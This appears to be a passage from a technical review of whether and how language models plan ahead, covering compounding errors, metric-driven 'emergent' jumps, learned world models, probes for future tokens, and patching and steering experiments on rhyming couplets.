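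A longer prompt explained part of the decline, so Sinha and colleagues tested whether the models' own mistakes explained the rest. They rewrote the record of earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion weights, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but they also got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text tends to follow a record full of errors with another error.

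Errors are therefore not independent, and they can compound faster than the formula implies. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes a simple model of this, in which the error rate at step t is about q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the rate at the first step and c is the influence of earlier errors. If both are 0.01, the error rate rises from 1% to 2.7% by step 100. The paper offers the equation as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

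With written reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models no longer showed the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Outcome training may have made them favor correct answers over likely continuations. But the setup also deleted the reasoning from previous turns, and the models did not refer back to their old answers, so they may have been unaffected by the bad record for that reason. Deleting the history also helped models without written reasoning.

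Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps a model could carry out in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. None of the models they tested without written reasoning managed more than six. With written reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Newer models have replaced all of these. In the 2026 tests by Corrêa and colleagues, leading models wrote valid plans of several hundred steps, which they had to find as well as write out correctly.

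Addition is unusually forgiving in one respect, because the numbers can be added in any order. A model could add them in groups, so 2,176 steps need not mean 2,176 sequential operations. But the scoring is strict, because Sinha and colleagues give no credit for correcting a mistake. They also say that in realistic tasks a model might depart from the plan it received and still succeed another way.

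The path-star models had the opposite problem from the models in this test. They could follow a branch but not choose the right one. Either problem could make a model fail a long task. One way to tell which is responsible is to give the model the plan and see whether it then succeeds.

### Smooth gains that look sudden

Scoring only complete answers can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, all of which must be right, and errors follow the compounding formula:

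| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14.0 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 16.0 | 1% |
| 90% | 18.0 | 12% |
| 95% | 19.0 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

In the last column alone, the ability seems absent until token accuracy reaches about 90%, then appears suddenly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the choice of measure can create such jumps. The paper uses this argument to challenge reports of emergent abilities, which seem to be missing from smaller models and present in larger ones. Quanta Magazine reports that larger models got steadily more digits right in addition problems, and that the apparent jump disappeared under a measure that gave credit for each correct digit.

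Later research has found jumps in performance that a change of measure does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two sets of multiple-choice questions to test models at several stages of training. Performance started to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain level. This held for accuracy and for two continuous measures, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities).

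*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares small models that differ only in their random starting weights. On addition, some learned to handle longer numbers and others did not, with few in between. The two groups remained distinct when models were scored by their highest loss on any token of the answer, a continuous version of requiring every token to be right.

The clearest evidence comes from tasks with a one-token answer, where a jump cannot come from multiplying probabilities across tokens. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability that Pythia models gave to the correct token on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. It stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next. Copying the later version's attention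 patterns into the earlier one immediately produced most of the improvement, so the jump reflected a change inside the model. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the path-star models that went abruptly from chance to near-perfect accuracy also had to name only one node.

There is some dispute about what counts as a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four increasingly large models would not count as one under the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps. A sudden rise in the share of valid plans is therefore weak evidence that a model has just learned to plan, unless a continuous measure, such as the probability of the decisive first action, also rises suddenly.

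### Why a likely plan need not be a valid one

The probability a model gives to a complete plan does not avoid these problems, even though it is continuous and covers the whole sequence, because a planning problem often has many valid plans that must share the probability. Suppose a truck must take four packages from Paris to London and has room for them all. The packages can be loaded in 24 orders and unloaded in 24 orders, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 valid plans without wasted actions.

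Now compare two models on a test that contains one recorded plan:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the recorded plan | 0.0017 | 0.30 |
| Log-probability of the recorded plan | −6.40 | −1.20 |
| Probability of all other valid plans | 0.9583 | 0 |
| Probability of invalid plans | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Chance that a sampled plan is valid | 96% | 30% |

Model A spreads its probability evenly over the valid plans. Model B has learned the recorded order and otherwise writes plans that fail. Judged by the likelihood of the recorded plan, B is much better, although A succeeds more than three times as often. The recorded plan's probability is only one term in the sum that gives the success rate:

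success = sum of P(plan) over all valid plans

A high probability for one valid plan does guarantee a high success rate, but a low one does not imply failure.

A model's most likely plan can also be invalid. Suppose A puts its remaining 4% on one invalid plan, to drive off before loading anything, which makes that plan 24 times as likely as any valid one. Choosing the most likely complete plan would then always give an invalid answer, while sampling from A at random would nearly always give a valid one.

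*The Coverage Principle* (2025) proposes measuring the probability that a model places on good responses, which it calls coverage, and notes that the usual loss can predict task performance poorly. Coverage matters because one can sample repeatedly and keep the good responses, though this requires a way to check them. If 5% of a model's plans are valid, 50 samples contain at least one valid plan 92% of the time. According to the paper's theoretical results, next-token training tends to improve coverage faster than it improves the loss.

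Loss is more useful for rough comparisons of general ability. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95 between a measure of loss and average benchmark performance across 31 language models. Even with such a strong correlation across many models and tasks, predictions based on loss can be far off for a particular kind of planning problem.

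### Legal turns without a coherent map

Checking that each token is legal, instead of comparing it with a recorded answer, allows for more than one valid plan. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that this measure can mislead too. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions if the columns are 1,000 discs high.

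Their main experiment used routes between the pickup and drop-off points of taxi rides in Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as north or south-west. They trained transformers to predict the next turn on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances, and random walks. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route for 97% of new origin-destination pairs.

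To test whether the models had learned the map, Vafa and colleagues compared the continuations a model accepted after different routes. They counted a continuation as accepted if the model gave every turn in it a probability above 1%.

- Compression uses two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both, so a model with a correct map should accept the same ones. The score is the share of cases in which it does.
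- Distinction uses routes that lead to different situations, where some continuations are legal after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these real differences that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the differences it makes that are real.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
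| Altered shortest paths | 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no model was quite perfect. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers. As a control, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

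They then forced the models to take detours by replacing some of their turns with random legal ones. Replacing 1% of turns reduced the shortest-path model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The random-walk model was far more robust, and still completed 74% of routes when three quarters of its turns were replaced. It completed 51% when those replacements were always the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. The models' success rates without detours had not revealed this difference in robustness.

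In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute part of this interpretation. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the random-walk model's hidden states with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they altered the hidden states to encode a different position, the model usually chose the right turn for the new position. They conclude that the model had an accurate map but sometimes lost track of the taxi's position, especially late in a long route when the taxi was still far from its destination. Strengthening the position signal raised success on their version of the detour test from 63% to 72% and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. This is good evidence that poor tracking caused some of the failures, though many remained.

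The models trained on shortest paths did much worse in the same analysis. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections from the hidden states of the unaltered shortest-path model, and the model completed none of the routes in their detour test. Vafa and colleagues' original conclusion still looks right for this model. Network design also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers substantially improved performance on the taxi task, but enlarging the hidden states helped very little.

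Beckmann and colleagues also found that the random-walk model represented the direction of the destination separately from which turns were legal. When they removed the direction information, the model still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations.

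## Reading future tokens from a model's hidden states

Beckmann and colleagues read a taxi's position from a model's hidden states, but the turns so far had already determined that position. Researchers can also probe for tokens that the model has not written yet, but finding them does not prove that the model planned, as the example of the model that counts in twos showed.

### Building a probe

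To build a probe, a researcher chooses a position i in the text, a layer of the model, and a distance k. The probe then has to predict the token at position i + k from the hidden state at position i. In the plan "load, drive, unload", the hidden state at "load" has "drive" at distance 1 and "unload" at distance 2. The model itself already predicts the token at distance 1, so the interesting distances start at 2. The procedure is:

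1. Run the model on many texts and store the hidden state at the chosen layer and position.
2. Record the token k positions later. To study planning, this should be the token that the model itself writes.
3. Train the probe on most of these pairs, without changing the model.
4. Test the probe on texts left out of its training, and compare it with simpler ways of guessing.

The simplest kind is a linear probe:

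P(token at distance k) = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the hidden state, W is a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and b is a list with one number for each token. Wh + b gives every token a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Training adjusts W and b to lower −log P, where P is the probability assigned to the correct token.

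Such a probe is simple but can have many parameters. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, has hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,400 tokens, so W has about 206 million entries. A probe of that size can learn a lot from its own training data, whatever the hidden states contain.

### When the probe learns the task by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this problem. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same probes on a control task, in which every word had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The tags had no linguistic meaning, so a probe could succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

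Selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task, from the linear probe's 97.2% to 97.3%, but it let the probe memorize most of the random tags. The larger probe's accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

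Control tasks have weaknesses too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they do not resemble natural language, because the best model for a control task is a pure memorizer. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the probes read a network with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, which makes selectivity hard to compare between models.

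A good control for a probe that predicts the future breaks the link between each hidden state and what follows it but preserves everything else. Suppose a probe uses hidden states from written reasoning to predict whether the model will succeed. If success is more common at some positions than at others, the probe could score well just by detecting the position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests for this by shuffling the success labels among hidden states at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate but the labels no longer match the questions. Each probe is scored by the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. The real probes beat the shuffled controls by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their scores.

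Another control is to probe an untrained network of the same design, which shows how much information reaches a hidden state without learning. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) applies this control to models that, like those of Monea and colleagues, separate the hidden states used for prediction from those that later positions read. The states read by later positions contained far more information about the previous token than the same states in an untrained network, so the extra information came from training.

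### Tokens just ahead

Research on probes for future tokens largely goes back to *Future Lens* (2023), in which Pal, Sun and colleagues tried to predict up to four tokens from a single GPT-J hidden state. They trained linear probes on 100,000 tokens from the Pile, GPT-J's training data, and tested them on another 1,000. They used only positions where the model predicted the next token correctly.

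At distance 2, the linear probes matched the model's own prediction about 25% of the time at a middle layer. This was only slightly better than a bigram baseline, which predicts from counts of adjacent tokens and was right 20.1% of the time. The baseline matters because the hidden state already contains a prediction of the next token, and that token often makes the one after it easy to guess. A model about to write "New" will often write "York" next, and a probe can learn this without detecting any plan.

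Another method reached more than 48%. Pal and colleagues copied a hidden state into a separate run of GPT-J, whose prompt consisted of ten vectors trained to bring out information about future tokens. This method uses the model's later layers to interpret the hidden state, so it can find information that a linear probe misses. However, according to the equations in *Future Lens*, the method also receives the correct tokens in between. It therefore has access to the token at distance 1 when it predicts the token at distance 2, which probably accounts for part of its advantage over the linear probes.

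Accuracy was also higher on more predictable text. It was 26% where GPT-J's confidence in its prediction was below 30%, and 95% where its confidence was above 90%. Accuracy was no higher on names of several tokens, so such names don't seem to explain the difference. Pal and colleagues showed, in one model and over a short distance, that one hidden state can contain information about several later tokens, but they did not call this planning.

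Token frequencies can also inflate a score. Commas and words such as "the" are so common that a probe can do fairly well without using the hidden state, especially if a prediction counts as correct whenever the right token is among the probe's top five. A unigram baseline, which always ranks tokens by how common they are, measures this effect. Ma and Rui (2026) used one in *Where's the Plan?*, where they trained linear probes on three open models continuing passages from the Pile. The probes' accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at distance 8 it was no better than the baseline at any layer.

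Even a short distance can be enough for planning if an earlier word depends on a later one, as in Hanna and Ameisen's example of "an accountant". *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applies the Future Lens approach to the choice between "a" and "an". The test included only cases where the model itself predicted both the article and the following word. In late layers, the hidden state from which the model chose the article also contained a prediction of the following word. A model would need this information for backward planning, but the probe does not show whether it affected the choice of article.

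### Properties of a whole response

Probes can also predict a property of a response instead of a particular token. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on hidden states from the prompt, before the model had written anything. They tried to predict six properties:

- the length of the response
- the number of reasoning steps in a solution to a maths problem
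- the animal that the model would introduce into a story
- the option that it would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether it would take the right side on a factual claim

Dong and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, in base and fine-tuned versions. Each probe had one hidden layer. They used 60% of the examples for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. The probes predicted all six properties better than chance, and they still worked when trained on one dataset and tested on another. Within each family of models, the probes did better on larger models. Dong and colleagues concluded that models plan at least part of a response as soon as they read the prompt.

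The main problem is that the prompt contains clues to the response. A question about why oceans matter invites a longer answer than a request for a date, and a story set in a forest makes a fox more likely than a parrot. A hard question is more likely to get a wrong answer. Testing on a second dataset does not remove these clues, because they can be similar in both. Dong and colleagues also had the models always choose the most likely next token, so each prompt fully determined the response. In principle, a powerful enough program could predict every property of the response from the prompt, without access to the model's hidden states.

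A prompt-only baseline, a separate classifier that predicts the same property from the prompt's text, would test this explanation. If it does as well as the probe, the probe gives no evidence of a plan. If the probe does better, the reason might still be that the model's hidden states capture the question's meaning better than a simple text classifier does. Dong and colleagues compared their classification probes only with random guessing.

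A harder test would sample several different responses to the same prompt. The prompt's hidden states would be identical each time, so no probe could use them to tell which response will follow. Researchers would instead have to probe a hidden state after the responses start to differ but before they reveal the property, and check whether it helps predict the property better than the words written so far do alone.

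Two of Dong and colleagues' other findings have simpler explanations than the planning-based ones they offer. The fine-tuned models were much worse than the probes at estimating the length of their own answers, and the base models' estimates were almost unrelated to the real lengths. They interpret this as a gap between what models plan and what they can report, but the probes had trained on many examples with known lengths, while the models had at most a few examples in their prompts. In other tests, the probes' accuracy was high at the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that planning weakens in the middle, but they had trained these probes on hidden states from the prompt, and the model might encode the same information differently once it starts writing.

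### Information that the model may not use

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment to test whether the information the probes found affected the response. They took the first sentences of 1,000 simple children's stories and asked models to continue each with a sentence introducing a new animal. They kept the stories where the model chose one of its four most common animals, usually more than 600 of them, and trained a probe to predict which one it would choose. On Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also tested, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. Random guessing among four equally common animals would score about 0.25.

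Hanna and Ameisen then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. At the prompt's last token, they replaced the hidden states at every layer with those from the other prompt. If the probe had found a plan that controlled the choice, the model should have switched to the other prompt's animal. It rarely did, and more than 70% of the time the animal did not change at all. They also point out that the words before the animal seldom suited only one animal. One continuation mentioned "a small, curious fox", but many other animals can be small and curious.

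This is a strong objection to treating an animal that can be read from a hidden state as a plan. It doesn't rule out every kind of forward planning, because the model could still use the original story's hidden states at earlier positions. If the story's setting affected the choice of animal, most of that influence would have survived the replacement. But then the information found at the last token would have been at most a minor cause of the choice.

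### How far ahead written reasoning is readable

When a model writes out its reasoning, a probe can follow how information about the answer develops. In February 2026, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, presented a method for this called Tele-Lens. It uses a small network with one hidden layer to transform a hidden state, then applies the model's own output layer to obtain probabilities for tokens:

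P(token) = softmax(GeLU((h + e)A)B × L)

A and B are the probe's learned weight tables, and GeLU is a simple nonlinear function. The vector e specifies how far ahead to predict, and L is the model's fixed output layer. The middle of the probe has only 256 numbers, which limits how much the probe can memorize. Separate probes predicted the next eight tokens, the final answer and the total length of the reasoning.

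The researchers used 12 tasks, each with up to 4,000 training problems and 500 test problems. They studied Qwen3-32B, which can reason in writing without further training, and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning. They intended the second model as an upper limit, since training on the tasks should make its reasoning more decisive.

The clearest result came from Parity, where the model had to say whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a list. The trained model went through the list one digit at a time. With one digit left to count, the probe gave the correct final answer a probability of 0.51, about the same as guessing. Once the model had counted the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 0.51 and 0.94.

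On questions that depend more on knowledge, probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. But on almost all tasks, these early predictions were less accurate than the model's answers with written reasoning turned off. Xu, Yu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression of the answer, not the result of a plan worked out in advance.

Their probes for later tokens also worked only over short distances. In the trained model, the probe's top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy generally fell for tokens further ahead, but it remained higher on tasks such as Parity, where the reasoning follows a regular pattern.

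The length probes illustrate how clues in the prompt can be mistaken for evidence of planning. They predicted the length of the reasoning well on Parity, but the reasoning in that task grows with the list of digits in the prompt. In another task, Cycle, the model had to determine whether two points in a graph were connected. The length of its reasoning depended on the route between the points rather than the size of the graph, and the probes predicted it poorly.

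These results are good evidence that the models had not worked out their answers in advance, but weaker evidence that they had no plan. Someone who doesn't yet know the total can still plan to count a list from left to right and then report whether the total is even. The regular reasoning on Parity fits such a plan, but it also fits a habit.

### Measuring shared information without labels

*Internal Planning in Language Models* uses a different method because a probe's score depends partly on what the probe can learn. Instead of training a probe to predict labels, the researchers trained a network to compress a set of hidden states into one of a limited number of codes. They made one code for the hidden states before the model starts writing and another for the last layer's hidden state at a later token. They then measured the mutual information between the codes:

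I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes. Mutual information is zero if knowing one code doesn't help predict the other. Suppose each code has two equally common values, and they match 80% of the time. The mutual information is then 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit if they always matched. Compression throws away some information, so the researchers compared values only within an experiment and did not treat them as direct measures of planning.

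In small transformers trained on a formal grammar, mutual information between hidden states ten tokens apart was about a fifth of its initial value. On short path-finding problems, the early hidden states contained more information about the second unknown node on the path than about the first. This could be because the model worked backwards from the goal, as the researchers suggest, or because the second node is easier to work out.

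Researchers can use the same method to look for paths the model did not choose. Each graph had two correct paths and an incorrect decoy path that shared no nodes with them. For problems the model solved, the researchers divided the information about the unused correct path by the information about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means the early hidden states contained more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. The researchers tested models trained to predict the next token and models trained to predict several future tokens at once.

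| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the models did more than store every path in the prompt equally well. The study calls this branch awareness, but the ratios do not show that the models compared the two correct paths. A search that works backwards from the goal would find nodes on both, and information about the unused path might remain in the hidden states without affecting the choice.

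### Interpreting positive and null results

If a probe tested on new texts outperforms word frequencies, a classifier that reads only the prompt, and the same probe trained on shuffled labels, the hidden state contains information about the model's later output in a form that a fairly simple function can extract. This is enough for some practical uses. Xu, Yu and colleagues used confident early predictions to decide when Qwen3-32B could skip its written reasoning. The model skipped it on 16% of the questions in one commonsense test, and its average accuracy across all tasks fell by 0.03 percentage points. But the information may not affect what the model writes. Ma and Rui could read upcoming rhymes from hidden states at line breaks even in models that made almost no use of the information at that position.

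A probe can fail to predict a future token even when the hidden states contain information about it. The probe may have been trained on too few examples. This may have happened in Ma and Rui's test at distance 8, which used only 1,000 training passages. The information may also be spread over several positions, while the probe reads only one.

The hidden state may also contain the information in a form that the probe can't use. Suppose it stores whether the count so far is odd and, separately, whether the last digit will add one. Together these facts determine the answer to Parity, but no linear probe can reliably combine them, because what each fact implies about the answer depends on the other. A probe with a hidden layer can, but it would then be doing the last step of the calculation itself.

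A null result is more convincing if the same method succeeds where the information should be present. The Tele-Lens probes did succeed on Parity once the model had counted the last digit. They also had a hidden layer, so they could in principle have combined the two facts. They failed one digit earlier, so the hidden states they read probably did not contain the answer in an accessible form. This is weak evidence about stronger models, and none of these studies probed the leading models of 2026.

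## Changing hidden states to test whether a plan is used

To test whether a model uses the information a probe can read from a hidden state, researchers change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. They often use rhyming couplets, in which the end of the first line restricts how the second can end.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have produced this same line in two ways. It may have improvised, choosing a word that made sense and rhymed with "grab it" only after writing "starving". Or it may have chosen "rabbit" at the start of the line and then chosen the other words to lead up to it.

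### Patching, steering and feature circuits

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run. On the carrot couplet, it could work like this:

1. Give the model a first line with a different rhyme, such as "He saw a carrot growing over there", and save the hidden state at the line break in one layer.
2. Give the model the original first line, but put the saved hidden state in place of the one it computes at the line break in that layer.
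3. Let the model write the second line many times, and count how often it rhymes with "there" instead of "grab it".

If the rhyme changes, the saved hidden state contained information about the rhyme, and the model's later computation used it. If the rhyme stays the same, the model may have taken the information from another position, such as "grab it", where the hidden states have not changed.

Steering adds a vector to a hidden state instead of replacing it. A common way to get the vector is to average hidden states over many example lines:

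new state = old state + m × (average for lines ending in "-air" − average for lines ending in "-it")

Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each line, so the vector mostly represents the difference between the two rhymes. The number m sets how strongly the researchers change the hidden state.

Researchers can also change one feature at a time. Besides attention, each transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. A transcoder is an extra network that researchers train to imitate the feed-forward network using a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero on any given text. They work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, and can then change it:

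new output = old output + (new activation − old activation) × direction of the feature

If a "rabbit" feature has an activation of 4, switching it off subtracts 4 times its direction, and pushing it to −4 subtracts 8 times its direction.

A feature circuit is a map of how features affect each other and the output. To find the circuit behind the word "rabbit", researchers take these steps:

1. Run the model on the couplet as far as "starving".
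2. Replace the feed-forward networks with transcoders, and add a correction for whatever the transcoders get wrong, so that the output on this text stays the same.
3. Hold the attention patterns fixed. These patterns determine how much each position reads from each earlier one, and with them fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is easy to calculate exactly.
4. Trace the strongest effects back from "rabbit", and group features with similar meanings.
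5. Change those features in the original model, and check that the output changes as the circuit predicts.

The last step is necessary because the circuit describes an imitation of the model, and the model itself might work differently.

### The "rabbit" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced the circuit back from "rabbit" and found an important part of it at the line break, before the second line began, although they had expected to find improvisation. Features at the word "it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit". The features for those words then helped produce "rabbit" at the end of the line.

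The researchers next suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break. The new line, as Maar and colleagues quote it, was "His hunger was a powerful habit". The last word changed, and so did the words leading up to it, from "like a starving", which suits an animal, to "a powerful", which suits a habit. This result fits the circuit for the word "like", in which the "rabbit" features activated features for making comparisons, which promoted "like". The same representation therefore affected both the later word and the earlier ones, as forward and backward planning require.

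In another experiment, they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature, which they had found in a different poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. They then added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight that ended in "light", adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which no longer rhymes but leads naturally to its last word.

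Adding a feature shows that the model can build a line around a word researchers choose. Suppressing a feature is better evidence of what the model normally does, because that feature was already active without intervention. The word "rabbit" does not appear in the first line, so its feature cannot be a copy of the input. But the most detailed evidence comes from a single couplet, and the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, either the model did not plan or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

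### Steering 23 open models

Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on it. Maar and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, counting base and instruction-tuned versions (those trained further to follow instructions) separately. They used steering because it does not require a transcoder.

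They chose ten families of rhymes, such as "-it" and "-air", and collected 105 first lines for each, using 85 to calculate steering vectors and keeping 20 for testing. For each of 20 pairs of families, they added the vector, multiplied by 1.5, to the hidden state at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. The model wrote 50 second lines for each test line, making 1,000 couplets.

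All the models except two small base models, which were already poor at rhyming, rhymed with the new family about as often as they normally rhymed with the original one. For each model and pair of rhymes, the researchers reported results from the layer and position where steering worked best, so the results show the best steering can do rather than its effect at a typical layer.

To test for backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model supply a new last word. For the carrot couplet, the model would complete "His hunger was like a starving" without seeing "grab it". If the model wrote a word that rhymed with "grab it" more often than chance, the earlier words in the second line must have been leading towards that rhyme. This line might well fail the test, because "wolf" and "dog" fit at least as well as "rabbit".

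Across all the couplets, all 23 models did better than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often the other rhyme families appeared. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning, their term for latent planning, is "a universal mechanism" present even in models with 1 billion weights.

They also examined how one model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, used the rhyme. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, which read from earlier positions independently. In four couplets, the researchers left the hidden states alone and replaced only the outputs of two heads with the outputs those heads had under steering. This reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between two continuations. The heads read from the end of the first line throughout the second line, but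 they significantly affected the output at only a few tokens, usually near the end of the line.

### Patching the line break

Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the planned word at the line break. Ma and Rui used activation patching to look for a similar representation in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion weights. They used five pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". At each position and layer, they replaced the hidden state with the one from the other line, and they sampled 20 completions per pair.

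Patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in most of the models. Patching the line break worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where the new rhyme appeared in 63% of completions at the best layer (95% interval 48% to 78%). When the researchers patched the line break in all layers at once, the rate was 67% in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% in each of the other 13 models. As a check, they replaced the hidden state at the last word with zeros or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather. These changes rarely, if ever, produced the new rhyme, so disturbing the model was not enough to produce it.

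In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked in the early layers but stopped working at around layer 30 of 62, just as patching the line break began to work. Ma and Rui call this a handoff, and they looked for the attention heads responsible. They first ran the model on the original line with only the hidden state at the last word replaced, and recorded each head's output at the line break. They then ran it on the unaltered line and inserted the recorded outputs of selected heads. Inserting the outputs of the five heads that read most strongly from the last word produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state. Random sets of heads had no effect.

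These experiments locate the information that determines the rhyme, but they do not test for backward planning. Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme at the end of the line, and their prompts already contained the first three words of the second line. Gemma-3-27B can also get this information from the last word as well as the line break. When Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to the line break, the model could still rhyme and plan well, and it failed only when they also blocked attention to the last word.

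### Changing the plan or changing the input

Maar and colleagues treat successful steering as evidence of forward planning, but this inference is doubtful when they steer at the last word of the first line. In the lower layers, the hidden state there mostly represents the word itself, so pushing it towards "-air" may have much the same effect as rewriting the first line to end in "there". The second line would then rhyme with "there" even if the model had no plan and looked back at the first line only when it reached the last word of the second.

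The layers where these interventions work support this objection. Last-word steering typically worked in lower layers. Four of the five successful patches Ma and Rui give as examples are from the first three layers, where the model has done little processing beyond reading the word.

Maar and colleagues address a related concern, that steering might simply replace a final token shared by all the words in a rhyme family. They reply that models represent many of these words as distinct single tokens, and that even words split into several tokens often end in different ones. This answers the concern well, but the vector could still represent the sound of the word the model has just read, which is information about the input.

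Steering at the line break is a better test, because a line break has no sound to change. It had a pronounced effect in only four of the 23 models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers also found a feature that was active on words rhyming with "night" and on the line break after a first line ending in such a word. It was not active on the line break after the second line, where the rhyme was already complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B did not respond to the line break in this way. For the other 19 models, the evidence of forward planning in verse comes mainly from steering at the last word, so the objection applies to it.

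The objection weakens the evidence for backward planning much less. Even if steering rewrites the input, the model must have used the new rhyme before the last word if the second line's earlier words suggest that rhyme even when the first line is removed. Ordinary couplets pass this test without steering.

Ordinary couplets might pass the test because of their topic. A first line about the night could lead to a second line about stars, after which "light" is a likely last word regardless of rhyme. Steering helps rule this out, because each vector averages over lines that end in many different words. But the test doesn't show how early the rhyme began to affect the line. A line ending "in the night" could pass because of the words "in the" alone.

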